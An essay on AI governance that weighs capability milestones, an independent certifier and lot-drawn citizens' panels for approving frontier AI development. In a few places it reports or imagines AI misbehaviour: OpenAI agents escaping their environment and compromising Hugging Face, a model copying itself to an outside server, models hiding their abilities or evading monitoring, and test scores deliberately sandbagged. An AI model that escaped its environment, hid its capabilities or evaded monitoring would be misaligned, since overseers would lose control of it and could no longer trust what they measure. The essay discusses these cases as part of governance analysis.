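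On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took this further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared, because otherwise cautious companies fall behind. They did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules. But they wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A citizens' body would be one way to do so, though they did not suggest it.

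Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which the company published its own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

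The figures in the Japanese summary strongly support the first point. They include scores on Anthropic's capability index. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of that group, says the index relies mostly on internal tests and is not directly comparable with Epoch's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
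| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 looks the most advanced of the four by loss alone, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the difference between GPT-4o and o3 largely to reinforcement learning. A review that started only when the loss fell would have missed that whole advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

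Kaplan would instead track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, among other things. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for other measurements, so the two proposals are closer than the headlines suggest. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call a perplexity limit worthwhile but would add other restrictions, because later training might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

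Perplexity has a further drawback for a citizens' panel, because a member who heard that the next model's loss would be 0.8 would learn almost nothing about what it could do to anyone. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Perplexity may therefore be more useful as an early sign to the certifier that a stronger model is coming than as the level on which citizens vote.

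### Who sets the levels

AI companies set most of the capability levels that now restrain them. Governments could set the levels instead, and OpenAI has encouraged them to. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

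Parliament could define each milestone in ordinary language, such as "carries out AI research without human direction", and let the certifier choose the tests for it. The certifier could then replace outdated tests without a new law. This would also give the certifier a good deal of power, since a slightly harder test could postpone a review by months. The certifier should publish the test and the pass mark before any developer's results are known, and explain to the panel any later change. Ministers should have no say in the test or the pass mark, since they might want to avoid an awkward vote.

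Developers have the most obvious reason to manipulate the result. They can postpone a test, submit an early version of a model, or give it too little computing time to do its best. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that manipulates perplexity by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear incapable. An auditor would notice that at once, but could easily miss a subtler version. Some changes are also hard to classify as cheating. If a company changes how it divides text into tokens, its score may shift for ordinary reasons.

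Competitors could also exploit the system. A company just below a milestone would benefit if the certifier halted the leader, so it might push for a strict reading of the tests until it reached the milestone itself.

The certifier would need people who could read training code and retest models themselves, and a legal right to do both. California has begun to build some of this. In September 2026, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for two bills that the state's legislature had passed. One would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would register AI auditors and make them independent and accountable. Neither bill would create a certifier whose finding could start a public vote.

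METR's work at Anthropic shows what may go wrong without stronger powers. In autumn 2026 the company let METR investigate how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. But a panel could hardly authorize the next stage based on conclusions whose evidence it was not allowed to see. The certifier at least would need to see everything and tell members in a closed session what the public version omitted.

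### How much changes during a review

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a horizon of H hours today becomes, after m months,

H × 2<sup>m/3.6</sup>

| Time until a decision | Growth in the time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7-fold | 126 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 272 hours |

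A standing panel might finish a review in four months. A government that first had to set up an assembly, which takes about four months, would need eight. The last two panels of the Paris Assembly each served for about a year. An AI panel that sat that long would see the horizon grow from about three working days to nearly seven working weeks, and by the end, the systems its early witnesses had described would be far behind the current ones.

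The trend may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, put growth at about the same tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth could also speed up. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the horizon would grow 4.7-fold during even a four-month review. Because equal multiples are not equally difficult, a tenfold rise in the horizon does not make a system ten times as useful or dangerous. The calculation gives a reasonable idea of how quickly evidence goes out of date but is a weaker guide to what the new systems will do.

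### Dates, events and early warnings

The simplest timetable would be fixed dates. Organisers could book witnesses and draw new members well ahead, and a developer could not avoid a meeting by hiding a test result. But at the present rate, a yearly meeting would allow a tenfold rise between votes. The United Nations created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, and *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first opportunity to review and strengthen them comes in 2027 or 2028. A two-year gap would allow a hundredfold rise.

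Under an event trigger, the panel meets when the certifier finds that a system has reached a milestone, so members do not have to meet when little has changed. But by the time the panel starts work, the system already exists and the developer has spent the money to build it.

An early warning would deal with much of this. If the milestone is a horizon of 100 hours and a review takes four months, the certifier should call the panel when the best system reaches 100 ÷ 2.2, or about 46 hours. But the horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that error would mean calling the panel at about 20 hours, which public models had already passed by November 2026. On the current trend, they would reach 100 hours around June 2027.

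A warning this early may be unnecessary. If METR's measurements were accurate, the 20-hour warning would come more than eight months before the milestone. The panel could finish four months early, having studied systems much weaker than the one it was authorizing. It would then need a short second meeting to check that its evidence still held.

Forecasts could help time reviews, though they change quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Cotra thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that the January forecast was not far off.

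The panel could also approve a limit in advance. If it met every six months, it might authorize development up to about three times the current horizon, because the horizon grows by roughly that much between meetings. A developer that stayed below the limit would never have to wait, but one that reached it early would have to stop until the next meeting. Members would still be approving abilities they have not yet seen, which is the main objection to a one-off authorization, but only for six months ahead instead of many years.

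It seems best for the panel to meet on fixed dates to set the limit for the next period, with an early warning that brings the meeting forward if progress is faster than expected.

### What happens while the panel deliberates

Suppose the certifier declares on 1 March that a developer has reached a milestone, and the panel has until 1 July to decide. If the review takes eight months instead of four, who benefits depends on the default rule.

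If development stops during a review, the developer wants a quick decision and will supply its evidence promptly. Delay helps competitors that have not yet reached the milestone, developers in countries outside the scheme, and anyone who opposes the system and wants to block it without winning the vote. They could ask for more witnesses and tests, and some of these requests would be reasonable. The panel would come under pressure to finish before it was ready.

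Larsen and colleagues warn that a halt could create an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that they are not yet allowed to use. When the halt ends, they can apply these methods all at once and quickly get near the level they would otherwise have reached. Someone may also steal or leak the methods during the halt. Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and because raising the limit gradually need not allow the whole burst at once.

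If development continues during the review, the developer benefits from delay. Each extra month raises the horizon by about 21%, which gives the company a good reason to dispute the certifier's finding and send documents late. By 1 July it might have a system twice as capable as the one under review, and customers who relied on it. The panel would in effect be deciding whether to recall a product. Letting development continue by default might be tolerable for a milestone that the government could easily reverse, but it removes most of the reason to require permission.

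The remaining option is to let development continue under a cap. The developer could keep running its existing systems, repair faults in them and carry out safety tests, but could not train or use anything above the level the previous panel had approved. Delay would then benefit companies that can improve their systems in ways the cap does not measure. Under a cap on perplexity, for example, a company with strong reinforcement learning could improve a good deal while the panel deliberated, as the step from GPT-4o to o3 suggests. A cap on several measures at once would leave less room for this, though some overhang would still build up.

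A cap probably serves the panel best if it has a deadline. Existing users would lose nothing, the developer would have no reason to drag out the hearings, and the members could take evidence on a system that stayed the same. If the deadline passed without a decision, the cap should stay in place and a second panel should meet by a fixed date, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken approval.

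### Disputed measurements

The certifier and the developer will sometimes disagree about whether a milestone has arrived. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold with two conditions. The company's capabilities must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation must be a plausible cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it.

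Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. When a threshold falls in the middle of such an interval, it is defensible to say either that it has been crossed or that it hasn't, so a law has to specify which part of the interval counts. If the whole interval had to lie above the threshold, a developer could postpone a review by keeping the evidence vague. If only the top had to reach it, there would be false alarms. For example, with a 50-hour milestone, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered a review in March 2026, although public models still had not reached that level in November.

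A sensible rule would be to hold the vote when the central estimate reaches the milestone and to issue an early warning, which costs much less, when the top of the interval does. In both cases, the certifier's finding should stand while a developer appeals. Otherwise, appealing would be the easiest way for a developer to gain four months.

### Systems that the public has not seen

A trigger tied to a product launch would come too late. 机器之心 reported that in early December 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model was well ahead of anything the company had on sale. Such models can do harm before any customer uses them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier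 development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Internal use also matters because, if the milestone is AI that does AI research, the system's most important work takes place inside the company that built it and may produce the next model. The certifier would therefore have to test systems during training and again before staff began using them widely. OpenAI already requires an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment of its Astra model, according to Lehane, so an outside tester would join an existing checkpoint. The company would still have to give notice before training began, or the certifier would not know what to look for.

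### Large jumps and small steps

A new model can also pass two milestones at once. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Milestones at six and ten hours would both have fallen between them. The panel should then hear evidence on both levels and vote on each separately, starting with the lower. If it approved the lower level, the developer could use only systems that stayed within that level until the panel voted on the higher one. Testing models at intervals during training would make these surprises less common.

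Progress through many small gains is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer must report any model whose horizon is at least 20% longer than its predecessor's, and it releases five in a row that each add 15%. It never has to report, yet the fifth model's horizon is about double that of the model it started from (1.15<sup>5</sup> is about 2.01). The certifier should therefore compare each new system with the last one a panel approved. It should also count improvements that involve no new model, such as better tools or more computing time per task, because they can make an existing system more capable without any training that would alert the certifier.

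## Selecting and replacing the members

Organisers could keep a panel sitting or draw one when the certifier calls a review. Either way, they would probably use the usual two lotteries, one for invitations and one for seats. The OECD found this method in 59% of the deliberative processes it had recorded, more than any other. A standing body would have to repeat the lotteries for years, replace people who leave early, and decide how many members should change between milestones.

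### Who accepts an invitation

Organisers need a list of residents to draw from. German municipalities keep separate registers, which complicated the first stage of the country's nutrition assembly. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, the organisers did not want to write to more than 80 municipalities at once and split the draw into 42 smaller ones, one for each combination of federal state and municipality size category. Britain has no register of residents. The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* reports that organisers of the national climate assembly there sent a fifth of their 30,000 letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes.

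Democracy Technologies reports an average response rate to invitations of 7%. The Conversation reports an average acceptance rate of 15%, with 4% for larger and more demanding assemblies and 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. Without weighting or quotas, assemblies tend to over-represent people who are well off, partisan or confident in their own abilities.

Suppose organisers write to 20,000 people, of whom 8,000 have a degree and 12,000 do not. If 10% of the graduates accept and 5% of the others, the pool contains 800 graduates and 600 non-graduates. A plain lottery would on average give graduates 57% of the seats, although they are 40% of the public. With a quota that matches the public, a panel of 140 would have 56 graduates and 84 others, and everyone who was sent a letter would have the same 0.7% chance of a seat. The quota can still look unfair to graduates, because within the pool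 each graduate has a 7% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has 14%.

Quotas correct this kind of imbalance well, but they cannot make the 5% of non-graduates who accepted typical of the 95% who did not. If half the public were worried about AI, and worried people were twice as likely as others to volunteer at every level of education, two-thirds of the pool would be worried. An education quota would not change that proportion.

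### Quotas on opinions

Organisers nearly always balance a panel by sex, age, place and some measure of income or education. The OECD considers this enough for representativeness, but says credibility sometimes requires balancing attitudes too. More recent evidence supports balancing attitudes whenever they bear directly on the decision. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, repeatedly asked 1,727 people in Britain which of two invented assembly candidates would represent them better. For an assembly on climate change, respondents cared most about whether a candidate shared their party, then whether the candidate shared their level of concern about the climate, and both mattered more than any demographic trait.

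The researchers then tested whether ordinary quotas would balance climate concern indirectly. They treated 1,151 of their respondents as a pool, drew 250 panels of 40 by each method, and compared each panel's mix of opinions with the pool's. The mismatch, expressed as seats that would have to change hands, was on average:

| Method | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
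| The same, plus party | 3.6 |
| The same, plus climate concern | 1.4 |

Party quotas hardly helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. The test was also mild, because it compared the panels with the pool they came from. A real pool would already differ from the public, and quotas on the wrong traits would not correct that. An AI panel should therefore have a quota on attitudes to AI. This would not be unusual. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (Yuille, Broad and colleagues, 2026) describes a British panel on energy use that was balanced by political views and climate concern as well as the usual traits.

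No list of quotas will prevent every imbalance, but the choice of software affects how bad the remaining ones are. Many organisers use programs that make volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. de Azevedo and Gölz note that these programs choose among only a few possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be picked together. Their own program gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, and it could handle 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried. When they removed one set of quotas, such as age, its panels were more likely to satisfy the removed quotas by chance.

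### Volunteers who misreport

Organisers can check a volunteer's age or address, but not whether they are worried about AI. A company's supporters could claim to be worried, or a campaign group's members could claim to be relaxed, if that improved their chances of being selected.

How much a lie gains depends on the selection program. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* describes two extremes. A program that raises the lowest chances as far as possible is fair to unlucky volunteers, but someone who guesses which kind of person is scarce can claim to be one and become certain of a seat. A program that only holds down the highest chances removes most of the reward for lying but may give many honest volunteers no chance at all. The authors propose to minimise

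highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

A perfectly equal lottery scores 2. In the example with graduates, the average chance is 10%, so the score is 14/10 + 10/7, or about 2.83, which is the best possible under that quota. In data from real assemblies, the compromise did nearly as well on each goal as the extreme designed for that goal. The compromise reduces the reward for lying but does not remove it, so organisers of an AI panel should probably ask about several attitudes and not announce beforehand which will have quotas.

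Organisers could still hold the final draw in public. In the procedure the same paper describes, they publish an anonymous list of balanced panels, usually 1,000, and draw one live. A volunteer who appears on 70 of the panels can see that they have a 7% chance of being selected.

### Members who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before its first session, because months may pass after the draw and members may drop out in that time. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, collected records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out disproportionately often. The researchers suspect ordinary mishaps, such as a childminder cancelling or a late change of shift, which are harder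 to cope with on a low income.

Organisers usually keep alternates, whom they have to choose before they know who will leave. Suppose a panel of 100 has 20 young members, each with a 20% chance of dropping out, and 80 older ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, four from each group will leave. Eight alternates chosen in the same proportions as the panel would include only one or two young people, but the panel would need about four. Some organisers avoid the problem by selecting a complete duplicate panel and paying everyone to attend the first day, which is expensive.

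Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would on average come closest to restoring the quotas. When they assumed that their estimates were exactly right, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool once the dropouts were known.

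The results were less clear for people who had actually dropped out of three American assemblies. The full method did best in one. In the other two, a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, probably because the estimates of each person's chance of leaving were poor. Methods resembling what organisers do now generally did worst. A citizens' body on AI would have no dropout records of its own at first, so starting with the simpler version would be sensible.

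Both versions assume that members leave independently. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) drop this assumption in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, since bad weather or a lost email can remove several people at once. On an AI panel, online abuse or a review called at short notice might do the same. Their method chooses a somewhat larger panel that should stay balanced even if the dropout estimates are wrong by a set amount. In tests on six Australian assemblies, greatly overestimating these errors usually did more harm than underestimating them.

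Gambhir and colleagues also found that robustness conflicts with giving volunteers equal chances of selection. A method that seeks only the most robust panel always picks the same people. In all six assemblies, the method of Assos and colleagues, adapted to choose a whole panel, guaranteed some volunteers a seat and gave others no chance of one. When Gambhir and colleagues forced the chances to be nearly equal, the worst breach of a quota grew by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. A standing body could reduce the conflict by choosing the panel with nearly equal chances and using the less equal method only for the alternates. The alternates would have to attend from the start, like alternate jurors, or they would vote on evidence they had not heard.

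### Representation across several panels

A single panel has too few seats to represent every small group. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, ask whether a standing body can make up for this over successive panels. In their example, the population has four groups and each panel has four seats.

| Group | Share of population | Proportional seats | First panel | Second panel | Both panels |
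|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A panel can't split a seat between C and D, so the two groups take turns, and the eight seats across two panels match the population exactly. If there are 80 people in all, each person has a 10% chance of serving on one of the panels. If a coin toss decides whether C or D goes first, each person also has a 5% chance of serving on the first panel.

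Kalaycı and Micha turn this into three requirements. Let n be the population size, k the number of seats on each panel and ℓ the number of panels.

- **Each panel:** any group of at least n/k people has a representative.
- **Over time:** any group of at least n/(tk) people has a representative somewhere in the first t panels.
- **Equal chances:** everyone has the same probability, ℓk/n, of serving at some point.

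Larger groups are entitled to proportionally more seats, though some of the results below guarantee only one. In a country of 60 million adults with panels of 150 members, a group would need 400,000 people to be guaranteed a seat on every panel, but only about 67,000 to be guaranteed a seat on at least one of the first six.

A group here means any set of people who resemble one another. The method measures how far apart people are on the chosen traits, because setting a separate quota for every combination of traits would be impossible. Six traits with three values each already give 729 combinations. A group's representative does not have to belong to it, but their distance from the group must be within a certain multiple of the group's own spread. A multiple of 1 would require a close match, and the requirement would mean little if the multiple were very large.

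Their three algorithms all give equal chances but differ in what else they guarantee:

| What the algorithm represents | Largest multiple |
|---|---|
| Each panel, and all panels together at the end | 26 for each panel, 6 for all together |
| Each panel, and the running total after every panel | Up to four times larger for each panel added |
| Only the running total after every panel | 19, however many panels there are |

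The first algorithm draws the members of all the panels at once, sorts them into clusters of similar people, and assigns one person from each cluster to each panel. The full set represents the population within a factor of 6, and each panel represents the full set within a factor of 2. The two errors combine to 2 × 6 × 2 + 2, or 26. Using this algorithm for AI would mean choosing the sixth panel on the same day as the first, years before the sixth panel met.

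The second algorithm protects small groups at every point in the series, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the series gets longer. It forms the smallest groups first, then merges them into the larger ones that earlier panels must represent. It never splits a group it has already formed, so each merger can leave the groups more spread out. For a single panel, the multiple can be 256 times larger in a series of six than in a series of two, though this is a worst case and real panels might do much better. Kalaycı and Micha could not establish whether another method would keep the multiple fixed.

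The third algorithm gets a fixed multiple by dropping the guarantee for each individual panel. The first panel is still covered because it is also the first running total, but the fourth could be unbalanced as long as the first four together were balanced.

All three require the number of panels to be known in advance, and nobody knows how many milestones AI development will have. They also assume that everyone drawn agrees to serve, and that one measure of distance captures how people judge similarity. The survey on climate assemblies tested this last assumption. A shared measure predicted between 69% and 76% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But very concerned people strongly preferred candidates as concerned as themselves, while fairly concerned people did not mind someone more concerned, and a symmetric distance cannot represent that difference.

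### When one panel takes an irreversible step

Representation over time is a reasonable aim when later panels can revisit earlier decisions, but it is not enough when the first panel can approve something irreversible. Group D would then get its seat after that approval, when its members could do nothing about it. Equal chances of serving do not solve this, because someone drawn for a routine review has much less influence than someone drawn for the irreversible decision.

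Before such a step, organisers should select the panel on its own merits, regardless of whose turn it is. This also gives a better guarantee, since the method Kalaycı and Micha use to draw their full set can select a single panel within a factor of 6 instead of 26. Increasing the panel from 150 to 300 seats would also help, because a group would then need only 200,000 people to be sure of a representative.

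The number of members also affects the vote. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report that the median assembly in an OECD database has 40 participants. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support among 40 randomly chosen people could easily be between 45% and 75% before they discuss it. A random panel of 151 has about an 11% chance of going against a 55% majority of a fully informed public, and reducing that risk to 0.1% would take about 950 members.

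Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, reach a more encouraging result for a different kind of decision, choosing the location of a public facility. The panel size their proof requires grows only logarithmically as the permitted risk of a wildly wrong choice falls, so reducing that risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 roughly doubles the panel. A close yes-or-no vote is harder, because a small sampling error can reverse the result. Both calculations also assume that nobody declines. If the pool is skewed on attitudes to AI, a bigger panel will reproduce the skew more reliably.

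A larger panel would also not remove what Spada and Peixoto call group effects. Once members start talking, their opinions are no longer independent, and two panels that start with identical views might reach different decisions because one has a more persuasive member. Spada and Peixoto suggest running several panels separately and combining the results, though they warn of the cost and technical difficulty. The cost seems justified before an irreversible step. If three panels of 150 heard the same evidence separately and disagreed, the public would have good reason to doubt any one of them.

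### How many members are new at each milestone

Rotation affects how much a panel remembers. Suppose each member serves for L months, terms are evenly staggered, and a milestone arrives every m months. The share of members who have joined since the last milestone is

m / L (at most 1)

| Length of term | Milestone every 4 months | Every 9 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 75% | 100% |
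| 18 months | 22% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 years | 17% | 38% | 100% |
| 3 years | 11% | 25% | 67% |

With nine months between milestones, only a quarter of the members who made the previous decision would still be serving under one-year terms, compared with three-quarters under three-year terms. These figures assume that members leave at a steady rate. East Belgium's council instead replaces a third of its members every six months, so over nine months either a third or two-thirds would be new, depending on the dates. If 15% of members also resigned early each year, the share of new members under three-year terms would rise from 25% to about 34%.

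Full replacement gives the same average share of new members at each milestone, but the share varies much more. If the whole panel changes once a year and milestones are nine months apart, about three-quarters of the intervals will contain a changeover, so each milestone will have either an entirely new panel or the same one as before. Organisers can balance a complete panel easily, and its members start together. But a developer that thought the current panel hostile could delay its application by a few months and get an entirely different one. With staggered terms, it would gain much less by waiting.

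Staggered terms make balancing harder. If 150 members serve for three years and a sixth of them leave every six months, each intake has 25 people, too few to meet 20 or 30 quotas. Organisers would have to choose newcomers who restore the balance of the whole panel, and volunteers' chances of selection would depend on who was leaving. Kalaycı and Micha's guarantees for successive panels do not cover this case, because they apply only to totals that begin with the first panel, whereas the sitting members are the last six intakes. Kalaycı and Micha leave open whether any consecutive run of panels can be representative.

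If a new panel is drawn for each milestone, no members carry over, however close together the milestones are. Developers cannot get to know the members beforehand, and organisers can set the quotas to suit the decision. But the lottery takes about two months, so it would have to begin when the certifier gives its early warning. Drawing from a standing pool, as Owen and Smith propose, would be faster. The pool's size should then be an exact multiple of the panel's, such as a pool of 6,000 for a panel of 200. Kalaycı and Micha show that a balanced panel drawn from a balanced pool represents the population when this condition is met. They also give an example in which choosing three people out of four leaves a third of the population without its representative.

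### The price of longer terms

Longer terms preserve more of what experienced members know, but fewer people get to serve. A panel of 150 takes in 150 people a year with one-year terms and 50 with three-year terms, or 1,500 and 500 over ten years. In a country of 60 million adults, the smallest group sure of a seat at some point in those ten years is 40,000 people with one-year terms and 120,000 with three-year terms.

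Fewer people would probably accept, too. At the average rate given in The Conversation, 20,000 letters would produce 3,000 volunteers, and at the rate for the most demanding assemblies they would produce 800. Either pool could fill 150 seats, but people in the smaller one are likely to be more unusual. The comparison is weak evidence about term length, because demanding assemblies also differ in size, subject and pay. A full salary, as in Guerrero's design, might offset some of the loss. Lighter duties might also help, like those of the 40-member energy panel that Yuille and colleagues describe, which met in eight blocks over two years. An AI panel could not always space its meetings this way if milestones came close together.

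The last worry is that members grow less like the public the longer they serve. Some of this is intended, because a panel that learned nothing would be no better than a poll. The risk is that members also absorb the assumptions of the experts and officials they see every month. There is little direct evidence on how fast this happens to people chosen by lot. A standing body could check by asking its members and a large sample of the public the same questions before each review. With 150 members, however, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points, so the check would catch only a large drift. It would also have to account for any change in public opinion on AI during members' terms.

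Each added year of term length improves continuity less than the one before. With milestones nine months apart, extending terms from one year to two raises the share of members who remain at the next milestone from 25% to about 63%. A third year raises it only to 75% and reduces the number of people who serve over time by a third. Two-year staggered terms therefore look like a reasonable compromise for routine reviews at that pace. For an irreversible step, a larger fresh panel should vote, with the two-year members available to explain what they approved before and why.

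## How members would gain expertise and pass it on

A fresh panel would have about four months to learn about a system that even its developers might not fully understand. Most members would arrive with no technical background, and everyone who voted at the previous milestone might have left. How much the newcomers would have to learn depends on which questions the law leaves to them.

### Dividing the questions

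In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, met to advise the county on its use of AI. According to public radio station KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. An auditor can measure a system's error rate but has no special expertise in how many errors residents should tolerate. Residents might reasonably accept more errors in emails than in emergency calls.

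An AI panel could divide its questions in a similar way. Specialists would establish what a system can do and whether its safeguards work. Members would decide how much risk is acceptable, whether the people exposed to it get a fair share of the benefits, and whether to trust the developer and the regulator. Trust depends partly on facts, such as whether the developer reported its last accident on time, but engineers can't calculate how much a late report should reduce that trust.

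Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post, separates four tasks:

- **Stating values.** Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society wants and how much risk it will bear for it.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it is urgent and needs expert knowledge, and because sharing the details could itself be dangerous.
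- **Responding to an emergency.** An assembly should help set limits in advance, and officials should act within them.
- **Reviewing what institutions did.** An assembly can judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

If a model under test copied itself to an outside server, for example, engineers would work out how. An official could immediately halt the project for up to 30 days, a limit set by an earlier panel. A panel would later ask whether the company had reported the incident promptly and whether the official had kept to the limit.

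The four tasks do not include voting on the next stage of development. Members would apply their values in such a vote, but they would also rely on a forecast of what an unbuilt system will do, which is closer to diagnosis. Renewing authorization therefore requires more of lay people than Xiyue does.

The difficulty is greatest when specialists disagree about catastrophic risk. Imagine a panel that has set a limit of 2% for the next stage. One respected witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and another puts it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, so the panel should refuse. But some statisticians prefer to average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root:

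√(0.001/0.999 × 0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.016

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.6%, so the panel should approve. If members had left the arithmetic to the certifier, the certifier would in effect have made the decision.

Lay members could not settle this dispute by checking the experts' work, but they could ask why the estimates differ. If the witnesses disagree mainly about whether the developer could detect a model hiding its abilities, the certifier might be able to run a test, and each witness could say beforehand what result would change their estimate. If they still disagreed afterwards, members would have to choose how cautious to be. Refusing approval whenever any witness's estimate exceeds the limit would give the most pessimistic witness a veto, while a majority rule would favour whichever side could supply more witnesses. Ideally, members would choose a rule, and the certifier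 would publish its method of averaging, before anyone had seen the estimates.

### What lay panels have learned about AI

The best figures on learning come from an online forum that Meta and Stanford University held over a weekend in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, from four countries, discussed how chatbots should behave and put questions to experts. Before and after the event they answered five knowledge questions, all of which the briefing material covered. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give the percentage who answered correctly. These are the results for three of the questions, with the average for all five:

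| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What chatbot "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What data language models learn from | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |
| Average of all five | 29.9 → 33.6 | 36.4 → 47.8 | 35.1 → 44.6 | 40.7 → 50.1 |

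Participants clearly learned something, though three-quarters of the Americans still gave a wrong answer or no answer when asked what data a language model learns from. On some questions, "don't know" answers fell as scores rose, so Chang and colleagues suggest that people were acquiring new knowledge more than correcting false beliefs. A control group of 1,108 people filled in the surveys without attending, which allowed a comparison of opinions, but the knowledge scores cover only participants. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing the same questions twice.

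During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI, with 60 people drawn by lot who met over three weekends. According to Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panel, 1,170 of the 16,200 people invited had signed up, and only three of the 60 members dropped out. The members tried out 15 applications of AI, questioned specialists and wrote nine messages about how AI should develop in Europe.

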